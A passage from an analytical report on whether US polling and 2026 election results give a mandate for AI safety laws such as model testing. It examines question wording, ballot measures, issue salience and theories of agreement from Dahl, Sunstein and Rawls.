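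A campaigner who reported only the 63 percent would therefore mislead people about what the public wants. The figure shows how strongly voters reject having no rules, and it might matter if Congress failed to agree on standards. It isn't a mandate for a ban while standards are available. This also weakens the case for a mandate to slow development, since a ban on more powerful systems is the strictest kind of slowdown. The institute didn't offer the speed limits that Amodei proposes, which fall somewhere between standards and a ban, as an option.

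### Three statements about control

Agreement in the survey was highest for three statements about keeping AI under human control. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Eighty-four percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

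All three used the agree/disagree format. The statement about Congress also asserts that the risk is serious before proposing the policy, so a respondent who doubted the danger but wanted Congress to look into it had no accurate answer. But people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given can't explain these majorities. If it added ten points to each, support without it would still be above 70 percent. More than a third of the sample would have had to agree only because of this tendency for the true figure behind the 84 percent to be below half.

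A bigger weakness is that agreement commits respondents to very little. The statement about smarter-than-human AI and the temporary ban both describe conditional prohibitions. Yet 82 percent agreed with the statement and only 21 percent chose the ban over standards, so at least 61 percent of voters accept the principle but don't pick the ban when they can have standards. The ban is broader, since it covers any system more powerful than today's, but the more important difference is probably that respondents were offered no alternative to the statement. The off switch question has a similar problem. The institute notes that researchers consider reliable shutdown unsolved and that its question named no mechanism. If nobody can yet build a guaranteed off switch, a law requiring one would prohibit the most powerful systems, and many of the 86 percent may not have meant to support that.

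The three statements are good evidence that voters want humans to stay in control of AI and that few people object to this goal, but they are weak evidence of support for any particular law.

### When the question states the cost

The institute's questions present the drawbacks of rules as critics' claims, which a respondent who distrusts the critics can ignore. Gallup made slower development part of the choice. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that in 2025, 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. Quinnipiac's question on independent standards, which also mentions slower development, had a similar result a year later.

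However, Gallup's wording favored the rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. Many people worry about their personal data, and someone thinking only of leaked passwords could choose the same answer as someone who fears losing control of AI. The word "maintain" also suggests that the rules already exist, which makes keeping them the cautious choice.

Delay is also easier to accept when nobody says what it would lead to. In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent (80 + 79 − 100) must want both the rules and the lead. Gallup didn't ask these people which they would give up if they had to choose, though Trump and Johnson say the country faces that choice. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between safety and innovation, a much smaller majority chose safety.

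### When respondents hear both sides first

The University of Maryland's survey of August 2025 came closer to a debate. Along with the briefing, the researchers gave respondents arguments for and against each proposal, and experts from both sides checked that the arguments were the strongest available. On AI that makes decisions about people, the Program for Public Consultation reports that between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Yet 79 percent then favored a government test for such programs, so at least 38 percent of respondents (79 + 59 − 100) supported the test despite finding an argument against it convincing.

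That is the best evidence for the premise, because these people considered the objection and supported the rule anyway. It doesn't show how much the arguments changed anyone's mind, since the researchers didn't report the level of support before the briefing. Support for the test has also been steady. The Program for Public Consultation found 81 percent in favor in 2024 (*Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*) and 78 percent in February 2026 (*Common Ground 2026*). A steady total can hide many people changing their answers, as Converse found, but random answers would have produced a result near 50 percent.

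This test is not a policy against catastrophe, however. The closest proposal to one in the Maryland surveys is an international agreement on large-scale AI. In 2024, 77 percent of registered voters favored an international agency, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, with the power to inspect large-scale AI projects. In 2026, 77 percent of adults favored a treaty.

Other pollsters found much less support for working with other countries. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards, 55 percent were in favor and 26 percent against. Its question included the objection that China would continue without restrictions, and it offered a "not sure" option, which 19 percent chose. In a May survey by Fox News (2026) of voters drawn at random from a national file, six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries, six in ten Republicans preferred that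 the country act on its own, and independents split evenly. The results may be compatible, since a treaty that binds China is more attractive than standards China can ignore. But support for international rules does depend on how the question is worded.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of a California bill published polls with opposite results. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill to 1,000 Californians as requiring developers to conduct safety tests and making them liable for catastrophic harm their models caused if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. It also presented arguments from both sides, including the opponents' charge that the bill's supporters were fear mongering. Fifty-nine percent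 supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it.

A month later the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll of about 1,000 likely voters in which 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the pollster's memo, gives the wording. Respondents read that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state and take jobs with them, but they read no argument in favor of the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". His bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, as The American Prospect pointed out, so few small startups had reason to worry.

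The Chamber's question was worse than the institute's, but it swayed many people, and only because they knew little about the bill beyond what the pollster told them. The institute's poll shows a sign of the same weakness. Although 59 percent supported the bill, only 47 percent said their representatives should vote for it, and 38 percent weren't sure.

In September the AI Policy Institute tried to settle the matter by writing a poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was skeptical of AI regulation. His involvement gives the result more weight, because the institute's stated aims include shaping public opinion as well as measuring it. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, after a description that mentioned audits, a new state board, lawsuits by the attorney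 general and the danger to open-source AI. When the pollsters set out each side's arguments more fully, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they also named prominent people and groups on each side, such as Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the figures were 48 and 33 percent.

The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 15, and they no longer had a majority of the whole sample. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks later. The questions differed, so the decline isn't due to argument alone, but one would expect support to fall in a real campaign, as voters hear more from opponents and learn where politicians stand.

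### What happened to background checks

A safety measure that polls well can do much worse in a vote after a real campaign, as background checks for gun buyers show. National polls regularly find 80 to 90 percent support for checks on all gun sales. In 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on whether to require them for private sales. Maine rejected the measure, with 48.2 percent in favor, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*. Nevada narrowly approved its measure.

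In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, Jonathan Robinson discussed his work with John Sides and Christopher Warshaw comparing about 200 state ballot measures with estimates of opinion in the same states. They estimated that 86 percent of Nevadans favored universal background checks, but the measure won only 50.4 percent of the vote. Across the measures, polls and votes tended to move together, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7, but the most popular proposals lost the most support at the ballot, including conservative ones such as parental consent for abortion.

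Robinson and his colleagues think part of the cause is a preference for existing law. In their survey experiments, support fell when the question made clear that a yes would change the law. Most of the people who changed their answers had been unsure or only weakly in favor, as the idea of non-attitudes would suggest. Some supporters may also not realize that a proposal is new. In a 2016 survey by Yale researchers that Ballotpedia describes, 41 percent of Americans thought federal law already required background checks for every gun sale.

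Mark Mellman, who polled for one of the gun measures, thinks the votes are less reliable evidence than the polls. In *Polls vs. initiative results*, he blames legal language on the ballot, misleading campaigns and party identity. When his firm tested several drafts of the ballot question for the same measure, support varied by 25 points. Opponents in Nevada told voters that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would become a crime, although the measure exempted such loans. He also points out that the gun measures passed in three of the four states that voted on them in 2014 and 2016, with support ranging from 48 to 63 percent across the four.

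Some popular proposals also keep their support when put to a vote. In *2023 ballot initiatives show value of policy polls for legislators*, Lewitus (2023) notes that 86 percent of Maine's voters approved a ban on foreign spending in the state's elections, after 79 percent of Americans had backed the idea in a national survey. Lewitus works for the Maryland program that ran that survey, but the vote result is on public record.

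Mellman's argument affects what should count as a mandate. If a false story about a niece turns someone against background checks, the vote is a poor guide to what that person would endorse with accurate information. But if people drop their support when they realize that the law would change, or when they see the proposal's exceptions and penalties, then the poll measured whether they liked an idea, while the vote measured their opinion of a law. A claim that the public has authorized a law needs support for the law itself. The Maryland surveys are useful because they present the opposing case without the false stories, though a briefing is much milder than a campaign.

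### Which AI measures have room to shrink

A measure with lopsided support can lose much of it and still have a majority. In the worst case, where every undecided person is an opponent, the margin it can lose is the percentage in favor minus 50.

| Measure | In favor | What respondents had heard against it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 86% | Nothing | 36 |
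| Independent safety standards (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% | It may slow development | 36 |
| Government test for AI that makes decisions about people (Program for Public Consultation) | 78% | Full opposing arguments | 28 |
| Company safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | 71% | A sentence of objections | 21 |
| SB 1047, joint wording (AI Policy Institute) | 62% | A sentence of objections | 12 |
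| Testing by government experts (AI Policy Institute) | 59% | A sentence of objections | 9 |
| Shared international standards (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | A sentence of objections | 5 |

Support for background checks in Nevada fell about 36 points between the poll and the vote. A fall of that size would leave the off switch and independent standards at about 50 percent, and every other proposal would lose. But that is too harsh for most of the rows, because respondents in the lower five had already heard some of the opposing case, so subtracting all 36 points would count part of the loss twice.

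Guns are also an unusually hard case, because owning one is part of many people's identity and the parties had taken opposite sides long before 2016. The institute found that 72 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans supported safety tests for AI before release. But Trump dismissed calls for regulation in the fall of 2026, after the survey, and Republican support could fall as it did on guns if opposing AI rules becomes a mark of party loyalty.

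Support for independent safety standards and for company testing before release could probably fall 20 points and still be a majority. Independent standards have the larger margin, but company testing has already faced some opposition. The government test for AI that makes decisions about people has a similar margin, and respondents had heard the opposing arguments at length. The off switch has 86 percent support, but the question mentioned no costs and no mechanism, so much of that support may disappear once someone proposes an actual requirement. International standards and testing by government experts could lose their majorities in an ordinary campaign, and a ban on more powerful systems doesn't have a majority when standards are also an option. SB 1047, the only proposal in the table that respondents saw with its audits, state board and lawsuits, had a margin of 12 points before its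 opponents had said much.

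## Whether support counts when voters rank AI low

The argument's third premise is that public support for testing AI models counts even when people vote on other issues. An opponent of AI rules could reject this premise while accepting that most Americans want companies to test their models, and that a majority would still want it after a hard campaign. The opponent might say that this support doesn't give officials much authority, because people tell a pollster they favor testing and then vote based on the price of groceries.

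Support can be weak in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. *Intensity* is how strongly a person holds a preference. A nurse may feel strongly that companies should test AI models before release but care more about her rent, in which case her preference is intense but the issue has low salience for her.

### Rankings and ratings

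Pollsters measure priority in two main ways. A ranking question asks people to name the most important issue, or the top few. A rating question asks how much each issue matters, one at a time. Even the economy, the leading issue of 2026, gets a lower percentage in a ranking. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84 percent of registered voters called it very important to their vote. But only about four in ten voters named it the most important issue facing the country, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

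For AI the gap is much wider. In October, 3 percent of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the country's most important issue, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. After the election, 1 percent told Cygnal that AI had driven their vote. Yet data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in the exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a similar result from NBC's exit poll, in which 23 percent called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major one.

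Rankings and ratings distort public concern in different ways. A ranking gives each respondent a single choice, so most issues must score low. If fifteen issues shared the answers equally, each would get about 7 percent. A rating lets people call every issue important. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. AI and data centers came well behind, at 56 percent. The two methods give different estimates of how many people care about AI, but both place other issues ahead of it.

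The polling firm TrueDot tested how much the wording of a rating question matters. In late October it randomly split a national sample of 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes; 33 percent reported an influence. Because the split was random, the 24-point gap must come almost entirely from the wording.

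| Survey | What respondents said about AI or data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | Drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Should be a priority for Washington in 2027 | 10% |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial to their vote | about 25% |
| TrueDot, October | Influenced their vote (could first say it hadn't) | 33% |
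| NBC News exit poll | Crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| TrueDot, October | Influenced their vote a lot or some (asked directly) | 57% |

OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and had an interest in low numbers. But the result of the survey's direct question was within a point of NBC's exit poll, which suggests that the sample was sound and that the exit poll's 56 percent is also inflated. The 33 percent figure may be slightly low, since some people say no to avoid a follow-up question. A reasonable estimate is that about a third of voters gave the issue real weight.

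Most of these questions were about data centers, but there is little sign that voters rank the dangers of AI itself higher. AI ranked well below the economy and living costs in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The same pollster found that eight in ten adults rated human control of AI as extremely or very important. In the poll that Jain described, nearly everyone who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction left it out of their top two issues.

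### What voters decided in November

The local votes on data centers were far more lopsided than any of these surveys. Mills reports that, of 41 ballot measures, voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped someone build one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Lundry, using a wider count of 47 measures, found that the restrictive side won 46, with a median of about 77 percent of the vote.

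Ohio alone had 21 data center measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists towns such as Conneaut and Defiance, which banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and others such as Granville and Piqua, which banned all data centers. In Wilmington, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

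The 47 measures were mostly in small places where data centers were already in dispute, and they drew roughly 260,000 votes, while recent midterm elections have drawn more than 100 million. But opposition is also common elsewhere. In CBS News' exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, as did 62 percent of Republicans.

Groups for and against AI regulation also fought each other by backing candidates. Their super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had its biggest competitive race of the general election in South Carolina. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

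Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, lost its most expensive contest. It spent about $15 million in a New York Democratic primary to support Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show whether Democrats in the district wanted it.

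In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, which suggests that voters were rejecting Republicans rather than choosing between the networks' views on regulation. The networks' wins are also weak evidence of what voters thought about regulation. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Supporters of AI safety such as Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Matt Little in Minnesota won or were ahead on the morning after the vote, as Curi reported, but they were Democrats in a Democratic landslide.

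In a different tally, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were AI boosters, based on the magazine's earlier scoring of every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). But that figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. That share may also be high, since Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on the scorecard's data center section.

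### An earthquake, or a vote about prices

Brad Carson called the result an AI earthquake. Bores said AI had made its "official debut" as the biggest issue in American politics. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked the "titans of Silicon Valley", who he said were digging bunkers for themselves while warning that their own technology could cause human extinction.

Four survey researchers make a more careful case in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), suggesting that the Republican Party's ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to its defeat. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, including about half of Republicans.

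The rival reading is that people voted about prices and the president. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42 percent of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22 percent as a vote for him. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) points out that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party all gave reason to expect a Democratic victory, though few people predicted one so large. Lundry calls it an affordability election in which data centers were the part of the problem that voters could see. Residents can vote down a building that they expect to raise their electricity bills, which they can't do with grocery prices.

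Evidence from campaign advertising is hard to interpret. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason. The magazine still thinks the issue mattered, and suggests that Republican candidates had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats with less to gain from it. The candidates who ran such ads may also have been in harder races.

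The two readings overlap, because someone who votes against a data center to keep her power bill down is voting about both data centers and prices. The surveys better support the reading that prices decided the election. But politicians seem to have responded to the anger over data centers. Andrew Mamo observed that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

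Mamo's view is between the two. He had advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan and thought voters were angry less about any specific use of AI than about a world "spinning faster and less and less in their control". But he was wary of claims of a national mandate, and said that banning data center construction across America would be a mistake.

### What a vote against a data center says about testing

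A testing law would apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. A town that bans a data center hasn't expressed a view on such a law, but its vote might be indirect evidence of support for one if people oppose data centers because they fear what the models running there can do.

Few people give harm from AI as their main reason for opposing data centers. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23 percent named higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. "Harms from AI" could include lost jobs as well as catastrophe. In the August survey in TPM, which let people explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life, such as noise. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026)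 cites a Texas organizer who said rural residents resented tax breaks for data centers in places where officials were closing schools for lack of money.

Some voters also oppose data centers while favoring faster AI development. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites an October CNBC survey in which nearly 55 percent of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a pause. But 40 percent of the same group opposed a data center within ten miles of their homes, and 29 percent favored one. Counting every vote against a data center as a vote to slow AI down would therefore misrepresent many of these people.

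The local results are a small warning for supporters of AI testing. Lundry found that advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers averaged 81 percent for the restrictive side, while five measures that set up a procedure, such as a citywide vote on big developments, without mentioning data centers averaged 51 percent. In Harwood, about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the approval of large industrial projects. Independent review is also central to most proposals for testing AI. Five local measures about land are weak evidence about federal AI policy, but they suggest that people are more willing to vote against something they can picture than for a process.

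Voters' choice between parties doesn't reveal much about their views on testing either. On Newsweek's scorecard, Republican and Democratic lawmakers had similar average views on AI safety and on regulation, and differed clearly only on data centers. So replacing a Republican with a Democrat changes the representative's position on data centers much more than the representative's position on testing.

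A weaker link between the two issues is the wish to have a say. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. People who feel that companies and officials are making decisions about AI without them may well want public oversight of the models too. Some may also have voted for a moratorium to slow AI down. It might have that effect, since Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of the data center capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. But we can't tell from the vote totals how many people had this in mind, so the evidence that the public supports testing still has to come from surveys about testing.

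### A mild majority against an intense minority

If that support is broad but weak, it raises an old problem in democratic theory, because majority rule counts weak and strong preferences equally. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl, who later criticized the idea of election mandates, asked whether the majority should still prevail when the minority cares much more about the outcome.

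Suppose sixty residents of a village would slightly prefer to close a footpath because it looks untidy, and forty need it to get to work. A vote would close the path, although the forty would lose far more than the sixty would gain. Dahl thought this problem was most serious when a large, intense minority faced a slightly larger, mild majority, but he doubted that any constitutional rule could solve it. People's feelings are hard to compare, and rules that protect minorities, such as equal representation of the states in the US Senate, protect some minorities whether or not they feel strongly and leave others unprotected.

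Judging by polls, AI testing isn't such a case. In Verasight's survey, 11 percent of respondents opposed independent review of the most powerful systems, while a little over half strongly supported it. For the opponents' feelings to weigh more in total, the average opponent would have to care more than four and a half times as much as the average strong supporter, even without counting the milder supporters.

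People's behavior suggests less intense support than their survey answers do, because choosing "strongly support" requires no money or effort. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, while most people who favor testing have never given money to support it. If intensity means what people will do for their side, AI policy looks more like a contest between a mild majority and an intense minority. An intense minority also favors regulation, and it paid for Public First's campaigns.

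Donations are a poor measure of intensity, however, because they also depend on wealth. A billionaire may give up less by donating $25 million than a nurse does by spending a weekend knocking on doors. What the minority stands to lose also matters. The villagers who need the footpath lose their route to work. A company that has to test its models before release loses time and money, which is a real loss, but one that governments also impose on makers of drugs and aircraft.

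The objection is stronger against stricter measures. A ban on more powerful AI systems could destroy some companies' main business and put their employees out of work, and only 21 percent of likely voters preferred such a ban to safety standards. Someone who takes Dahl's problem seriously could therefore accept mild support as a mandate for testing but require much firmer support for a ban.

### Why popular rules fail to pass

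Low salience also helps explain why governments often don't do what majorities want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in every US state on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. They combined national surveys with census data because few people had been interviewed in some states, and then checked whether each state's policy matched the majority view there.

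Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. States where more people favored a policy were more likely to have it, so public opinion had an influence, but majority support was often not enough. Policy matched the majority more often on salient issues, and salience was one of the strongest influences they found.

Part of this pattern may come from the polls. Surveys measure views on salient issues better because people have usually thought more about them, and the estimates for obscure policies may include many guesses. A majority in a poll can also shrink a great deal during a campaign, as the votes on background checks for gun buyers showed. Lax and Phillips studied states, and Congress may behave differently. Still, they found that majorities in the states often go without policies they favor, which undermines the common argument that the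 public would have AI rules by now if it really wanted them.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He argued that managers usually got the rules they wanted because voters weren't paying attention. A politician gains little by mastering a technical subject that voters ignore, so lawmakers rely on the expertise of business, as do journalists. Business representatives also often sit on the informal committees that work out the details. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. When voters start paying attention to an issue, as they did with executive pay, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and its expertise counts for less.

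Model testing fits this description in several ways. It is technical, the companies know far more about their models than any legislator does, and the people who advise legislators didn't expect voters to care. In April, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff said AI and data centers would be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

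Data centers illustrate the other half of Culpepper's theory. They were hardly a political issue in 2025. A year later, voters were overturning their councils' decisions, Democratic campaigns and their allies had spent $140 million on ads against data centers, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was sponsoring a bill to keep consumers from paying for data centers' power grid upgrades. Husted still lost to an opponent who called him "the face of data centers in Ohio".

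Unlike Culpepper's managers, who mostly wanted the same thing, AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic helps fund a campaign for stronger safeguards, while an OpenAI co-founder helps fund the campaign against them. Quiet politics could therefore produce an AI law as well as prevent one, but the companies would have far more say in writing it than the public would.

### What low salience takes away

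The rankings count most heavily against the claim that voters have instructed officials to act on AI and would have grounds to complain if officials did nothing. Voters in TrueDot's survey ranked data centers fourteenth out of fifteen issues, so a member of Congress who deals with prices and health care first is following their priorities. The surveys don't show that many people would hold inaction on AI against a member, although Representative Trahan can say that people expect Congress to act.

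Low salience weakens *permission* much less, since permission requires only indifference, and it doesn't cancel *authorization* either. Voters seldom name aviation safety or meat inspection as the most important issue facing the country. If a low ranking took away officials' authority to act, Congress would lack authority for most of the laws it passes. A ranking shows which problems people want addressed first, and a legislature can address more than one.

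Voters' ranking of issues matters more when two goals conflict. If a rule on AI made electricity or groceries noticeably more expensive, the ranking would be good evidence that most voters would rather do without the rule. Testing probably wouldn't raise prices noticeably, because its direct costs fall on a few very large companies. A general slowdown in AI development might hurt voters financially if it reduced investment and jobs, so the ranking is a more serious objection to a slowdown than to testing.

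Lax and Phillips's findings, together with Culpepper's, give officials another reason not to dismiss a quiet majority. A legislator who ignores every such majority leaves those issues to whoever is paying attention, which on AI is mainly the industry. Public support for an AI law may still be mild, but the lack of one is weak evidence of whether people want it.

A defender of the stronger claim could reply that people shouldn't have to rank a danger highly before officials owe them protection from it. Almost nobody tells a pollster that dam inspection is the country's most important issue, but if officials skipped inspections and a valley flooded as a result, its residents would have a serious complaint. The same could be true after an AI disaster. The residents' complaint, however, would be that officials had failed in their duty to protect them, and officials have that duty whether or not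 polls show support for inspections.

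## Whether people must agree on the reasons for a rule

The argument's fourth premise is that supporters of an AI measure need not share the policymaker's reason for it. Similarly, people who live below a dam may want the state to inspect it because they fear a flood or because inspections would lower their insurance premiums, and nobody expects them to agree on a reason first.

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require independent evaluators to check powerful AI models for serious dangers before release. A parent supports it because a chatbot gave her son dangerous advice. A trade unionist supports it because he wants to protect his members from hurried automation. A programmer supports it because she thinks a future AI system could escape human control, which is also why its sponsor wrote it. Under the premise, all three count as supporters.

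There are good arguments that people need not agree on the reasons for a rule. A law regulates what people do, so a company has to run the same tests whether voters wanted them because they fear pandemics or because they dislike billionaires. Neither voters nor members of Congress have to give reasons for their votes. Few people support a law for exactly the same reasons, so if only those who shared the legislator's reason counted, an opponent could shrink any majority by asking its members enough questions about their reasons.

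Having several different reasons for a rule can strengthen the case for it. Someone might hear three arguments for a testing law, give each a 40 percent chance of being sound, and think that any one of them would be enough to justify the law. If the arguments are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22 percent, so the law has about a 78 percent chance of being justified. This calculation ignores arguments against the law, which can add up in the same way. It also assumes that all three arguments support the same law, which may not be true.

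The opposing worry is that agreement without shared reasons may be little more than a coincidence. Two neighbors who agree on nothing else about a nightclub may both sign a petition to close it, one because of the noise and the other because he owns a rival club.

### Agreeing on a decision and leaving the principles open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), which describes how people in a legal dispute reach a decision when they disagree about fundamental principles. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, and they offer no more theory than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

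Judges with incompatible theories of free speech might still agree that a city may not fire a librarian for criticizing its budget in a letter to the newspaper. They can compare her case with earlier ones about public employees and leave their theories out of the opinion.

John Stuart Mill described the idea before it had a name, observing that people with different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends". Sunstein began the first of his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, with that passage. His article is mainly about law, but he ends the lectures by suggesting that such agreements also play a large role in democratic discussion. It is therefore reasonable to apply the idea to voters, though they differ from judges in ways that matter later in this report.

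Sunstein values these agreements because they promote social stability and let people who differ deeply show each other respect. A court that rules against someone on narrow grounds does not tell her that her deepest convictions are false. Narrow decisions also suit people who have little time and many cases to decide.

But Sunstein doesn't think agreement makes a decision right. Stability is worth little if the arrangement is unjust, and the people who reached the agreement may have left out those it harms. Narrow decisions can also conflict with each other, and then somebody has to reason more generally to decide which should prevail. AI rules could easily conflict in this way. Congress might require tests for a popular chatbot but exempt a more dangerous model because it helps to design drugs. Supporters who had never discussed what the tests were for would have no common basis for deciding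 whether the exemption was a mistake.

In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations from agreement on particular practices. People who agree on a phrase such as "freedom of speech" can write a constitution together while disagreeing about what it requires. Once they live under the constitution, they also need to agree on practices.

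Public opinion on AI includes agreement on general formulations and agreement on specific practices. The 86 percent of likely voters who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" agreed on a formulation, since the question named no mechanism. The 71 percent who supported company safety tests before release agreed on something closer to a practice. A mandate for a testing law requires agreement on the practice, because people who accept the phrase "human control" may want tests, a ban, or nothing that Congress could write into a statute.

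### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

The political philosopher John Rawls set a higher standard for agreement. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could stay united over generations when its citizens will always differ about religion, morality and the purpose of life. He answered that they could agree on a political conception of justice, a set of principles for society's main institutions that includes the basic liberties.

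Each citizen would endorse these principles for their own moral reasons. A religious believer might support toleration because true faith has to be free. A follower of Kant or Mill might derive the same liberties from the value of autonomy or individuality. Someone with no general philosophy might think that the political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls calls such an agreement an *overlapping consensus*.

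A *modus vivendi* can look the same, but each side keeps to it only while it suits its interests. Rawls's example is a treaty between two hostile states, drafted so that neither gains by breaking it. If conditions change, either state may pursue its goals at the other's expense. He also describes Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they accepted toleration, it was only because neither side could dominate. To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, Rawls asks whether each group would still support the principles if it became the most powerful.

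Agreement on AI testing is not an overlapping consensus in this sense, because it concerns a policy rather than a conception of justice. Congress could repeal the policy without changing anyone's basic rights. Supporters of testing also don't need moral grounds. For example, a company might support it because the cost would hurt a smaller competitor.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because Rawls doesn't demand an overlapping consensus on every law. He writes that within a framework of just institutions, people can often reach a working agreement because their interests converge. They must support the framework itself on moral grounds. Most people who argue about AI testing already accept that Congress may pass laws and that voters may replace its members, so a testing law passed in this way doesn't need its own moral consensus. For Rawls, converging interests would not be enough if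 a rule restricted basic liberties. A law that made it a crime to publish certain AI research, for example, would limit freedom of speech.

His question about power is still useful to ask about a coalition. Suppose each supporter of testing could write AI policy alone. The parent might keep the tests and add rules for children's chatbots, in which case her support is secure. The trade unionist might replace the tests with limits on automation, which would mean he supports testing only because he lacks the power to get what he wants.

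The programmer may be no more reliable. Rawls doubted that utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total welfare, would always protect basic liberties, since restricting some people's liberty might increase the total. Similarly, someone who cares only about lowering the risk of catastrophe might drop public testing in favor of secret government control of the laboratories if she thought that was safer.

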